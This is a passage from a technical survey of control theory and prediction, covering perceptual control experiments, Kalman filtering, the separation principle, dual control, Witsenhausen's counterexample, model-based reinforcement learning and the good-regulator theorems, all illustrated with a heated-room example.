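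The perception a person controls can differ from the one an observer would first guess. Parker (2018), in the doctoral thesis *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach*, describes a 2014 study by Richard Marken, a psychologist who worked with Powers, in which people followed a target with a cursor. Marken increased the sideways gap between target and cursor, which should affect tracking only if people control the visual angle between the two rather than the vertical distance, as everyone had assumed. Tracking got worse as the gap grew, and a model that controlled the angle fitted the data better than one that controlled the distance.

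### What the tracking studies found

In Powers's 1978 runs, which lasted about a minute each, the handle's correlation with the disturbance was normally stronger than 0.99, while its correlation with the cursor was normally below 0.1. This is surprising because the disturbance could affect the subject only through the cursor. A conventional analysis would have discarded the cursor as irrelevant to the behaviour.

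The systematic review by Parker, Willett and colleagues found 13 studies, with 53 participants in total, that simulated people's tracking with a perceptual control model. Parker's thesis contains an earlier, more detailed version of the review. Six studies reported correlations of 0.961 to 0.999 between the model's cursor and the participant's. The largest sample was 20, and by Parker's count an author was the only participant in five studies. Most of the 13 studies tested a model on the same data used to fit it, which tends to overstate the model's accuracy.

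Parker also warns that a close fit may only show that the participant was good at the task. If a practised person and a model both keep the cursor close to the target, their results will agree closely whatever goes on inside the person. The correlation between disturbance and handle has a similar weakness. The cursor's position is the sum of the two, so if the cursor barely moves, the handle's movements must be nearly equal and opposite to the disturbance. The correlation therefore shows that people control the cursor, but not how they do it. A controller that estimated the disturbance and cancelled it could produce the same figures.

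Some results are harder to explain away. In a 1986 study, Marken had six people use two game paddles to keep three cursors a constant distance apart, although the paddles could move only two of them. The distances had stability factors of about −11, against about −1 for the positions of the two movable cursors. A model in which two higher loops set the reference values of two lower ones matched the participants' movements with a correlation of 0.98. This is fairly direct evidence that a hierarchy can do such a task, though it doesn't rule out other designs. In the 2017 study with 20 participants, a model fitted to one person predicted that person's later tracking better than a model built from everyone else's data, and the fitted parameters changed little over a week.

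Comparisons with rival models are few and rather lopsided. In a 1999 study, Bourbon and Powers compared a perceptual control model with two models in which the target's movement directly caused the hand's movement, with no correction. Both rivals failed once the computer disturbed the cursor. But when the target moved at a constant speed in a regular pattern and nothing disturbed the cursor, the perceptual control model did slightly worse than a rival. Parker thinks the gap would have been wider if the model had included a realistic reaction delay. Most current theories of movement combine feedback with prediction, so models without feedback don't represent them well.

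Powers (1999), in *An experiment with a simple method for controlling an inverted pendulum*, balanced a simulated pole on a cart with a hierarchy of five simple loops, and a user could send the cart to any position with a mouse. This task seems to require foresight, because the cart must first move left to make the pole lean right. Johnson, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot*, used a robot that balances on two wheels to make the first direct comparison between a perceptual controller for a mobile robot and a linear quadratic regulator, a standard engineering controller. An engineer derives the regulator's gains from a model of the robot and a cost function, but when the robot runs, the regulator also just multiplies current errors by fixed numbers. The study therefore compares two ways of designing feedback and provides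 little evidence about whether an agent needs to forecast.

### Delays and hidden targets

Feedback takes time, so the target may have moved before a correction reaches the hand. In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) measured how 28 participants coped with this delay while following a target with a joystick. The cursor lagged 221 milliseconds behind a target that moved irregularly, but only 54 milliseconds behind one that moved up and down in a smooth, regular wave. Visual corrections take at least about 100 milliseconds, so participants following the regular target were not simply reacting to where they saw it.

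The proposed explanation changes only the target's perceived position. If a target moves at 10 centimetres a second and the signal is delayed by 150 milliseconds, the target is 1.5 centimetres ahead of where it appears to be. The new model adds a multiple of the target's velocity to its perceived position, and an ordinary feedback loop then holds the cursor to the shifted position. Parker and colleagues fitted models with and without this velocity term to some trials and tested them on others, using a range of built-in delays. For the regular wave, the new model reproduced the timing of participants' movements better at delays above 85 milliseconds, and their position better above 170. For the irregular target it had no clear advantage, although people could see the target's velocity there too. The researchers suggest that people could not foresee which way the irregular target would turn.

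This is a good reply to the claim that feedback cannot cope with delay. However, the shifted position is a forecast of where the target is now, much like the forecast made by the cat in the 1943 classification, which runs to where the mouse will be. The model therefore still relies on prediction, although it does not represent the target's whole pattern of movement. Parker and colleagues also did not compare it with models that make probabilistic forecasts.

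Tracking a hidden target is harder to explain. When a target with a regular movement disappears behind a screen, people can keep following it for a while, though their timing slips and their movements shrink. The loss of accuracy suggests that feedback matters, but something other than current perception has to keep the hand moving. Powers proposed an "imagination mode", in which a loop sends the setting meant for the loops below back to its own input, where it serves as a perception. As Parker notes, nobody had tested this with a model of tracking, although a 2017 model of self-efficacy (people's confidence in their own abilities) used it. Reorganization had hardly been tested either. One study had followed a single participant for six minutes and found that the gain rose with practice, but none had modelled the process itself.

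Planning would also have to rely mostly on imagination, since someone choosing between two distant alternatives cannot yet perceive the result of either. The paraglider, for example, is choosing between a lower mountain and a higher, riskier one. If she imagines each climb by treating a loop's setting as the result, both climbs succeed and she chooses the higher mountain. To take account of the chasm, she needs to estimate how often the lower loops will fail, which requires a model of the mountains and of her own abilities.

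## Optimal control with a separate estimator

Optimal control theory, which engineers developed from the 1950s onwards, starts from a model of the surroundings and a number, called the cost, for how bad each outcome is. Powers tried to do without both. The theory's best-known case is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and a random disturbance, and an observation is a weighted sum of the state and a random error. The quadratic cost is a sum of squared deviations and squared actions. The disturbances and errors are Gaussian, or normally distributed. Under these conditions, the best possible agent combines a predictor that has no goal with a controller that ignores uncertainty.

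### A filter and a feedback law for the room

In this example, the heated room loses no heat. Each step brings a random disturbance with variance 1, and the thermometer's error has variance 2. The penalty for each step is the squared deviation from 20 degrees plus twice the squared heating, and the agent tries to minimize the average penalty per step over a long run.

Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born American engineer, published the filter that bears his name in 1960. In a linear Gaussian system the belief is always a normal distribution, so the Kalman filter has to keep track of only a mean and a variance. Let p be the variance of the prediction before a reading. The filter moves the estimate from the prediction toward the reading by a fraction p/(p + 2), called the Kalman gain, so an uncertain prediction gives way more than a confident one. The reading reduces the variance to 2p/(p + 2),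 and the next disturbance adds 1. After many steps, p settles at the value for which

p = 1 + 2p/(p + 2)

This simplifies to p² − p − 2 = 0, and the positive solution is 2. The Kalman gain is then 2/4, or 0.5.

The controller's gain comes from working backwards. Suppose a room x degrees off target has a total cost from now on of sx², beyond the unavoidable cost of the disturbances. If the controller heats by u, the cost is x² + 2u² in this step and s(x + u)² afterwards, because the deviation becomes x + u. The total is lowest when u = −sx/(s + 2), which makes it x²(1 + 2s/(s + 2)). This must equal sx², so s satisfies the same equation as p and is also 2. The best heating is therefore u = −x/2.

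If the filter predicts 17 degrees and the thermometer shows 19, the filter estimates 18 and the heater adds 1 degree. The filter takes the heating as an input, so its next prediction is 19. This prediction is made after the action is chosen and includes its effect, whereas Rosen's anticipatory controller acted on a forecast that its own action then made false. The filter also does not predict 20 just because 20 is the target.

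Turning the dial to 22 would double the heating to 2 degrees and leave the estimate at 18. A worse thermometer affects only the filter. If its variance is 6, the equation becomes p² − p − 6 = 0, so p is 3, the Kalman gain falls to 1/3 and the estimate is 17.67. The heater still supplies half the difference between the estimate and the dial setting.

### Why separate designs lose nothing

The separation principle guarantees that designing the filter and the controller separately works as well as designing them together. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses the term certainty equivalence for the form of the resulting controller, which applies the control rule for a fully visible state to the estimate.

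The usual proof completes a square, and the room is simple enough to do this by hand. Whatever the heating u, the cost of the current step plus twice the squared deviation at the next one averages

2x² + 2 + 4(u + x/2)²

When we add this up over many steps, the terms with twice the squared deviation cancel, because each appears once as the next step's deviation and once as the current one. This leaves an average cost per step of 2 + 4(u + x/2)². The 2 comes from the disturbances, and no controller can avoid it. An agent that could see x would set u to −x/2, making the second term zero.

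If an agent has only a belief about x, with mean m and variance 1, the average of (u + x/2)² is (u + m/2)² + 1/4. The heating u appears only in the first term, so the best choice is u = −m/2. The uncertainty adds 4 × 1/4 = 1 to the average cost, bringing it to 3. An exact thermometer would reduce that cost by up to 1 per step, but no choice of heating can make the existing thermometer more exact.

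The argument also requires the variance of the estimate to be independent of the heating. This holds because the agent knows how much heat it has added and can subtract the effect from every later reading, so the equation for p contains no u. Independence is harder to establish in continuous time, where the control affects the observations immediately and the observations affect the control, so a nonlinear controller might conceivably extract extra information from the data. The problem does not arise in discrete time. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, report that early proofs often simply assumed this independence. They address the problem by allowing only control laws for which the feedback equations have a unique solution for every possible noise path.

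How much the filter helps depends on the case. A proportional controller that heats by half the deviation the thermometer shows has an average cost of 4 in this room. Lowering the gain to 0.29 reduces the cost to 3.09, which is only 3 per cent worse than the optimum, and the controller needs no memory.

The Gaussian condition matters least of the three in the name. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves that separation still holds when the initial state has some other distribution, though the filter is more complicated. The mean of the belief is sufficient because the cost is quadratic. In the room with two possible temperatures, acting on the most probable one led to too much heating. The mean of that belief was 18.55 degrees, which calls for 1.45 degrees of heating, and the nearest available setting, 1, was the best.

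With other cost functions, the controller needs more than the mean. If the pipes burst below 15 degrees, an agent that is less sure of the temperature should keep the room warmer, even if its best estimate is the same. Certainty equivalence then fails, but the controller can still work from the filter's output. As Georgiou and Lindquist recount, W. Murray Wonham proved a separation theorem for more general cost functions, under many technical assumptions.

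### Estimation and control as mirror images

In the room example, the filter and the controller have the same equation because the penalty on squared deviations equals the variance of the disturbance, and the penalty on squared heating equals the variance of the thermometer's noise. With other numbers the solutions differ, but the equations keep the same form. A large penalty on heating makes the controller respond weakly to deviations, just as a noisy thermometer makes the filter respond weakly to readings. Kalman and Bucy (1961) called this link between filtering and control the Duality Principle.

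The estimator's variance is calculated forward in time, and the controller's number s is calculated backward. If the agent starts out knowing the exact temperature, the variance of its successive predictions is 1, then 5/3, then 21/11, and so on toward 2. The controller's s takes the same values, counting back from the last step that matters. At that step the only penalty for a deviation is its own square, so s is 1. One step earlier s is 5/3, and two steps earlier it is 21/11.

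In *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, Todorov (2008) argued that Kalman's version of the duality is an accident of the linear case. It pairs the matrix that governs the controlled system with its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged), but a nonlinear function has no transpose. It also pairs the controller's cost with the variance of a belief. If costs correspond to negative logarithms of probabilities, a cost that rises steeply around the target should correspond to a narrow distribution, so the cost should be paired with the inverse of the variance.

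Todorov therefore proposed a different pairing, which also works for nonlinear systems. In the room example, we can show this by dividing all the costs by 4, which changes no decision. A deviation of x then costs x²/4, which is, up to a constant, the surprise of a thermometer reading of exactly 20 in a room that is x degrees off. Heating costs u²/2, which is the KL divergence, in natural logarithms, between the possible next temperatures with the heater on and those with it off. The future cost of a deviation is x²/2. Todorov showed that e to the power of minus this cost is proportional to the probability that an unheated room, starting x degrees off, would produce a reading of 20 now and at every later step. We can therefore work out the future cost of a deviation from the probability of those readings.

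Todorov's duality holds only if pushing the state has a low cost in directions where chance moves it strongly and a high cost in directions where chance hardly moves it. We can always rescale the costs to achieve this for one room, but no single scale works for two rooms that cost the same to heat if only one is draughty. His scheme therefore gives every estimation problem of the usual kind a matching control problem, but gives only some control problems a matching estimation problem. He conjectured that the rest may have none. Later work turned the pairing into a way of choosing actions by inference. The duality also relates two problems, not two parts of the same agent, so an agent in the draughty house still needs to know both how noisy its thermometer is and how much it minds the cold.

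### Actions that also teach

Separation fails when actions affect how much the agent will know. Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Aleksandr Feldbaum pointed out that a control signal can have two jobs, to steer the system and to investigate it, and he called the combination dual control. (The name has nothing to do with Kalman's duality.)

Suppose the agent doesn't know how strong its heater is. A setting of 1 adds either 0.5 or 1.5 degrees, with equal probability. To keep the example simple, heating carries no penalty, the thermometer is exact and there are no random disturbances. The room is at 20 degrees now, but during the next step someone will open a window and the room will lose 4 degrees unless the heater makes up for it.

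A certainty-equivalent agent leaves the heater off at first, since the room is already on target. When the window opens, it assumes the heater has average strength and sets it to 4, which adds either 2 or 6 degrees. Either way, the room ends up 2 degrees off target, at a cost of 4. A more cautious agent accounts for the uncertainty and chooses 3.2, because a setting that is too high does more damage with a strong heater. This lowers the expected cost to 3.2. The best strategy is to turn the heater on briefly before it is needed. A setting of 0.2 takes the room to 20.1 or 20.3, at an average cost of 0.05, and reveals the heater's strength, so the agent can then compensate exactly for the open window.

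If the unknown were a constant heat loss, the agent would not need such an experiment. The loss adds to the other changes, so the system stays linear when we treat the loss as a second hidden variable, and the agent learns about it equally well whatever it does with the heater. An unknown heater strength is a hidden variable that multiplies the action, which makes the system nonlinear.

The same thing can happen with a sensor. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) considers linear systems in which the action changes how strongly the sensor responds to the state, such as a heater whose fan makes the thermometer more responsive. The estimation error then depends on the action. In the paper's one-variable example, the last action still follows the certainty-equivalent rule because no later action could use better information, but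 the action before it doesn't follow the rule and isn't even a linear function of the estimate.

### Two porters and one thermometer

Separation also depends on memory, which the usual statement of the theorem tacitly assumes. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise in which the best rule is nonlinear.

In one example, two porters try to keep a room at 20 degrees. The night porter acts first and knows the exact temperature, but pays to change it. The morning porter can heat or cool the room for free, but has only an inexact thermometer and no note from the night porter. In the standard case, the starting temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the night porter pays 0.04 times the square of the temperature change. The total cost is this payment plus the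 squared deviation from 20 degrees after the morning porter has acted.

If the night porter does nothing and the morning porter uses the thermometer reading as well as possible, the expected cost is 0.96. The best pair of linear rules hardly improves on this. Witsenhausen's idea was for the night porter to leave the room at either 15 or 25 degrees, whichever is on the same side of 20 as the original temperature. This makes the room's temperature a message to the morning porter, who on reading 23.8 can be almost certain that the room is at 25 and cool it by exactly 5. The expected cost falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the night porter's adjustment. Using more than two levels lowers it further, and *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reports a best value of 0.1669, against 0.1673 for an earlier numerical solution.

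Nobody knows a formula for the best pair of rules in the standard case, and a recent preprint claims to explain why. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, give an exact boundary between the cases where linear rules are best and the cases where they are not. If the initial deviation has at most half the standard deviation of the thermometer's error, linear rules are always best. Beyond that, they are best only if the night porter's costs are high enough. On the other side of the boundary, Lu and Li claim, no optimal rule for the night porter has an exact description in terms of finitely many pieces of well-behaved functions such as polynomials and exponentials, because the ratio of the temperature left to the temperature found never settles down at the extremes. (Simple rules may still come very close to the optimum.)

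Lu and Li's formula disagrees with earlier work in at least one place. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* states that, with the standard initial deviation, linear rules are known to be optimal at a cost factor of 1, which is 25 times the standard value. The new formula puts the boundary at about 3.9, so linear rules should not be optimal at 1. The advantage of a nonlinear rule may be too small for numerical methods to detect. Lu and Li's own searches covered 192 combinations of parameters and found improvements on the best linear rules in 39 of them, all on the side of the boundary where the formula allows them.

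*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) lengthens the chain, so that a porter in the middle has to read a message and pass it on with the same change of temperature. The paper also shows that linear rules are optimal again if each porter knows everything the earlier ones observed. In that case, if only the final temperature and the earlier porters' payments count, the cost is zero, because the last porter knows exactly what to correct.

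A single agent with a perfect memory keeps all its past observations, so it has no reason to send itself messages through the room. An agent that forgets is in the same position as the porters. Its optimal policy can include leaving a note or putting the keys by the door, and one can't design its estimator without knowing what its earlier self was trying to convey.

### Optimal for the model, fragile outside it

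Even where separation holds, it guarantees the best performance only if the model is right. Engineers also care about robustness, or how wrong the model can be before the feedback loop becomes unstable. When the controller can measure the full state, a linear-quadratic controller in continuous time is guaranteed to keep the system stable as long as the actuator, the device that carries out the action, is more than half as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit. In 1978, the engineer John Doyle proved that there is no such guarantee when the controller relies on a Kalman filter's estimate of the state.

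His counterexample has two linked variables that both grow without control. The controller can push only one of them and observe only the other. Suppose the penalty on deviations is 60 times the penalty on control effort, and the disturbances are 60 times as strong as the measurement noise. Doyle's formulas then show that the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 1 per cent stronger or 8 per cent weaker than the filter assumes. Larger penalties on deviations or stronger disturbances can make these margins arbitrarily small.

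The heated room tolerates much larger modelling errors. If its filter assumes the wrong heater strength, the temperature stays under control unless the heater is ten times as strong as assumed. This tolerance is specific to the room. The optimality theorem doesn't guarantee it, so an engineer has to check it.

The filter uses the model to predict the effects of the agent's own actions. If the actuator is stronger than assumed, these predictions have errors that depend on the control, and the next action uses the resulting estimate. One remedy Doyle thought promising was to design the filter for additional, fictitious disturbances, so that it gives less weight to its predictions and more to its observations. The filter then estimates less accurately if the model is right, but the agent as a whole is safer if the model is wrong. So an estimator and a controller that are each optimal can work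 poorly together in practice, and an agent may do better with a deliberately inaccurate model.

### Planning over beliefs

There is a general solution that covers dual control, and it treats the belief itself as the state. Richard Bellman, the American mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, described how to solve a problem of many steps by working back from the end. Applied to beliefs, his equation is

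V(b) = min over u of [c(b, u) + Σ P(y | b, u) V(b′)]

Here V(b) is the lowest expected cost from belief b onwards, c(b, u) is the expected cost of the current step, and b′ is the belief the filter would produce after action u and observation y. The sum runs over the possible observations. The filter and the probabilities represent prediction, c represents the goal, and the minimum represents choice.

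The agent described by the equation will accept some cost to get information, even though the equation has no term that rewards information. In the room with two possible temperatures, let q be the probability that the room is at 18 degrees. Adding no heat has an expected cost of 4q, adding 1 degree costs 1, and adding 2 degrees costs 4(1 − q). The agent can choose the action with the lowest expected cost. As q increases, this lowest cost rises to 1, stays at 1 while q is between 1/4 and 3/4, and then falls. The thermometer reading was worth 0.24 earlier because it could move q from 0.4, where the lowest cost is 1, to 1/7, where it is less.

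A graph of this shape never bends upwards, so the average cost after a free reading can't be higher than the cost without it. A reading that could only move q between 0.3 and 0.6 would have no value, however much uncertainty it removed, because the agent would add 1 degree either way. In the example of the unknown heater, the small test costs 0.05 and the agent would expect to lose 3.2 without it, so the equation favours the test without any added instruction to explore. An agent in the T-shaped maze goes to the cue for the same reason.

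The drawback is the amount of computation. A policy has to specify an action for every sequence of readings the agent might see. With three heater settings and two possible readings, there are 3 policies for a single decision, 27 for two decisions with a reading in between, 2,187 for three and over 600 trillion for five. Good algorithms discard most of these without examining each one, but the problem remains hard in general. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning of this kind over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size.

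LQG control can be solved exactly because its beliefs are simple, whereas most other agents have to approximate. The engineer can calculate the variance in advance, so the controller only has to track the mean, and the optimal policy is one multiplication per step.

### Model predictive control

The most common approximation in engineering is model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, acts, and plans again. *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control* (van de Laar, Özçelikkale and Wymeersch, 2021) counts it as one of the two most prominent approaches to control under uncertainty. The other is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

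At each step, the controller obtains an estimate of the current state. It uses the model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and finds the sequence with the lowest total cost. It carries out only the first action in that sequence, takes a new observation and repeats the calculation with the horizon moved one step forward.

Suppose the room is at 18 degrees and the horizon is two steps. With the costs used above, the best plan is to add 0.91 degrees now and 0.36 in the next step. The heater adds 0.91, but a draught takes away 0.5, so the room reaches only 18.41 degrees instead of 18.91. The controller then plans another two steps, starting with 0.72 degrees, twice what the old plan had for this step. The increase is partly due to the draught and partly to the new horizon, which counts the benefit of heating now over one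 more step. With an unlimited horizon, the first action would have been to add 1 degree.

The method handles limits easily, such as a heater that can't add more than 2 degrees, because the planner can ignore sequences that exceed them. But at each step it computes a plan rather than a policy, so it responds to new observations when they arrive but doesn't anticipate them. In its ordinary form it would leave the unknown heater off until the window opened, like the certainty-equivalent agent.

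### When the agent has to learn its model

All the examples so far assume that someone has supplied the model. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns the model from experience and then plans with it. The model is usually a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The obvious procedure follows the separation principle, with one part of the program making the predictions as accurate as possible and another finding the actions with the highest predicted reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the two parts are then optimized for different objectives, and that more accurate predictions may not help the agent choose better actions.

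Suppose, for example, that the room loses heat in proportion to how far it is above 10 degrees, so that it loses 1 degree per step at 20 degrees and 3 at 40, but the agent's model allows only a constant loss. If its data are spread evenly between 10 and 40 degrees, the constant that fits them best is 1.5. A controller that corrects the whole deviation and adds 1.5 for the expected loss keeps the room almost half a degree too warm. A constant of 1 fits the data less well but holds the room at exactly 20, because it is the correct loss at 20 degrees, the only temperature that matters for the task. If the model could represent the loss correctly at every temperature, there would be no conflict between fitting the data and controlling the room.

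Lambert and colleagues measured the effect on two standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and making the half cheetah, a two-legged figure, run. They trained 1,000 models for the pole task and 2,400 for the half cheetah, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward the agent received by planning with it. Agents with more accurate models tended to receive more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data covering the whole range of states. In the pole task, reward also peaked at a quite different point in training from accuracy on new data.

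In one experiment, they started with a model that earned a reward of 176 at balancing the pole. They then adjusted the network's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible while keeping the predictions accurate. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on test data improved slightly. The usual measure of accuracy can therefore miss errors that greatly reduce the reward. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because it was a deliberate search for a bad model in a single simple task, with the final reward averaged over five trials.

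A planner can also select for such errors itself, because it picks the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan may look good only because the model is wrong about it. Suppose ten plans would each really cost 10, and the model's predictions have random, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 8.5 on average. With a thousand plans it will be about 6.8, and the chosen plan will still cost 10. Searching more plans therefore widens the gap between predicted and actual cost. If some plans lead into situations the agent has never experienced, where the model's errors are larger, the planner will tend to choose those. This can't happen in the LQG problem, because the model is assumed to be exact.

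Researchers have tried to reunite the two objectives. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to data near the best course of action. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best course beforehand. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the reward the agent can expect. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from those the model generates. The model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's predictions look unrealistic. The algorithm was competitive with earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks that need a lot of exploration.

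*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) classifies the proposed solutions, but still calls the best way to learn a model an unresolved question. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis, describes the objectives of model and policy as "neither fully aligned nor fully separable". It argues that the mismatch is often tolerable while an agent has a single task in a stable environment, where a model that is accurate only along the agent's usual path is enough, but that it matters more when the environment changes.

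A change of goal causes the same problem. The model with a constant heat loss of 1 degree per step is right when the dial is set to 20. If someone turns the dial to 30, where the room loses 2 degrees per step, the same model leaves the room almost a degree too cold. The agent then has to learn new predictions because its goal has changed, even though the room is the same.

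## Theorems that a good controller must model its surroundings

Optimal control starts from a model that someone supplies or the agent learns. The proportional controller and Powers's loops have no such model, yet they control fairly well. Several theorems nevertheless seem to show that any successful controller must contain a model of what it controls, whether or not its designer put one there. If that were true in a strong sense, goal-directed control would entail prediction, and a theory of agents would not need to add prediction separately. How much the theorems prove depends on their definitions of "success" and "model".

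### Requisite variety

The oldest of these results, Ashby's law of requisite variety from the 1950s, rests on counting possibilities. Suppose the room is at 20 degrees and will next lose 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees. The heater receives the value of the loss in advance and has three settings, which add 0, 2 or 4 degrees. At any one setting, the six losses lead to six different temperatures. A given final temperature can therefore come from at most one loss per setting, or three losses in all, so there must be at least 6/3 = 2 final temperatures. The heater reaches this minimum by adding 0 for a loss of 0 or 1, 2 for a loss of 2 or 3, and 4 for a loss of 4 or 5, so the room always ends at 20 or 19 degrees. With only two settings, there would be at least three final temperatures.

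The law can also be stated in terms of entropy. Six equally likely losses have an entropy of 2.58 bits and three settings have at most 1.58, so the final temperature has an entropy of at least 1 bit. The law limits what a controller can do, but it has little to do with models. A heater that chose at random among six settings would have enough variety but would still control the temperature badly, because it also needs the right response to each loss.

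### The theorem of 1970

Ashby returned to this matching of responses to events with Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that a regulator, meaning a controller whose task is to keep a system within acceptable limits, must model that system. They also concluded that the brain, if it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

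In Conant and Ashby's theorem, S is an event in the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which R and S determine together by a fixed rule. A regulator is a table p(R|S) that gives the probability of each response to each event. The probabilities of the events are fixed. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator maps S to R, with exactly one response to each event.

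A small example illustrates the proof. A room starts at 20 degrees and loses 1 degree on a calm night and 2 on a windy one, with each kind of night equally likely. The heater adds 1 degree on calm nights, and on windy nights it adds either 1 or 2 with equal probability. The room therefore ends up at 20 with probability 0.75 and at 19 with probability 0.25, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. This can't be optimal, because making two probabilities more unequal always lowers the entropy, and the heater can shift probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. If it always adds 2 degrees on windy nights, the entropy falls to zero.

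The same argument works for any system, so an optimal regulator never mixes responses that would lead to different outcomes for the same event. It may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, such as adding 2 degrees with a gas heater and adding 2 degrees with an electric one. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Keeping only one of these responses leaves the outcome unchanged and gives the regulator a single response to each event.

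### What the theorem counts as a model

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though only unnecessarily complex ones. A bigger problem is that "model" here means only that the response is a function of the event. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem actually shows that an entropy-minimising agent must have a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby then interpret as a model. Suppose the walls are so thick that the room loses 1 degree per night in any weather. The simplest optimal heater adds 1 degree every night. This constant response is still a function of the weather, so the heater counts as a model of the weather even though it carries no information about it.

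The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the event, so it never has to work out what the event was. Most controllers discussed so far respond to the outcome instead. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it primitive, because an error has to occur before the controller can correct it. A cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools, but this is only a backup. If ice-cold air is blown past the cow, its brain temperature rises without first falling, because the skin has already sensed the cold. Conant and Ashby say the theorem covers error control too, but the regulator is then a model in a weaker sense.

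The theorem also leaves out the goal, so a regulator can achieve low outcome entropy and still fail. A heater that reliably brings the room to 35 degrees has an outcome entropy of zero, just like one that holds it at the desired 20.

Replacing entropy with expected utility restores the goal and also allows for a regulator that receives only evidence about the state, such as thermometer readings. Two sets of readings that lead to the same belief call for the same action, so the action of the simplest optimal regulator depends only on the belief. But the regulator need not compute the belief. In the room with two possible temperatures, the best action changes only when the probability of 18 degrees passes 1/4 or 3/4. For a single decision, a controller that distinguished only these three ranges would do as well as one that computed the exact probability.

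### One memory for many tasks

A later repair of the theorem makes the agent keep more than this by limiting its memory and varying its task. The agent receives evidence about the state, stores something in memory and then loses the evidence. It learns its task only afterwards, and must act on the task and its memory alone.

Suppose the thermometer readings arrive in the morning, and in the evening the occupant announces two numbers: how much she would mind wasted heating, a, and how much she would mind a cold room, b. The heater should come on when the probability that the room is cold is above a/(a + b). If a and b are always equal, the memory needs only one bit, for whether the probability is above a half. If the occupant may announce any values, the memory has to distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.7. When a = 13 and b = 7, for example, the threshold is 0.65, so the heater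 should stay off at 0.6 and come on at 0.7.

Any two different probabilities have a threshold between them, so each belief needs its own memory state. But two sets of readings that lead to the same belief never require different actions, so the smallest sufficient memory does not distinguish them. Its contents therefore correspond one to one with the agent's Bayesian beliefs about the state.

This comes much closer to the claim in the 1970 paper's title, but only under two conditions. The tasks must be varied enough to distinguish every pair of beliefs, and a thermostat's single task is not enough. The memory must also be as small as possible, because an agent with spare space could store the raw readings and work out its answer in the evening. The repaired theorem requires the agent to remember a belief about the room's present state, but not anything about how the room changes.

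### The internal model principle

A second line of theorems, in control theory, does concern how the surroundings change. It is called the internal model principle, and Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham gave a version for linear systems in 1976. The principle explains why a running total of past errors removes the proportional controller's two-degree shortfall.

Suppose the room loses 1 degree per step, and the controller adds twice the current error plus the sum of all past errors. The room starts at its target of 20 with the total at zero, so the heater stays off and the temperature falls to 19. The error is now 1, so the heater adds 2 degrees while the room loses 1, and the temperature returns to 20. The total is now 1, so the heater supplies 1 degree at every later step and the room stays at 20. Engineers call the running total an integrator. When the error is zero, the integrator stays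 constant, as the heat loss does, so the controller can keep cancelling the loss.

The integrator fails if the loss changes. If the loss repeats the cycle 1, 2, 1, 0, the error always equals the latest change in the loss, so the room is one degree too cold for two steps, then one degree too warm for two steps. To remove the error, the controller must be able to produce the cycle 1, 2, 1, 0 by itself, which it could do with four running totals, one for each step. In general, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain something that generates signals of the same kind.

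Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate the principle for systems with discrete states and separate its assumptions:

- An environment produces the disturbances, and nothing influences it. The controller acts on a plant (here, the room) and can observe the plant's full state.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
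- Once it is there, the controller's changes of state no longer depend on what it observes.
- Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs with only one state of the plant and controller.

Here, a model is a map that assigns a controller state to each state of the system it models. Running the system for one step and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then running the controller for one step. The map may assign the same controller state to several system states. Under the first three assumptions, the controller is a model of the whole settled system, including itself. Adding the fourth assumption makes it a model of the environment alone.

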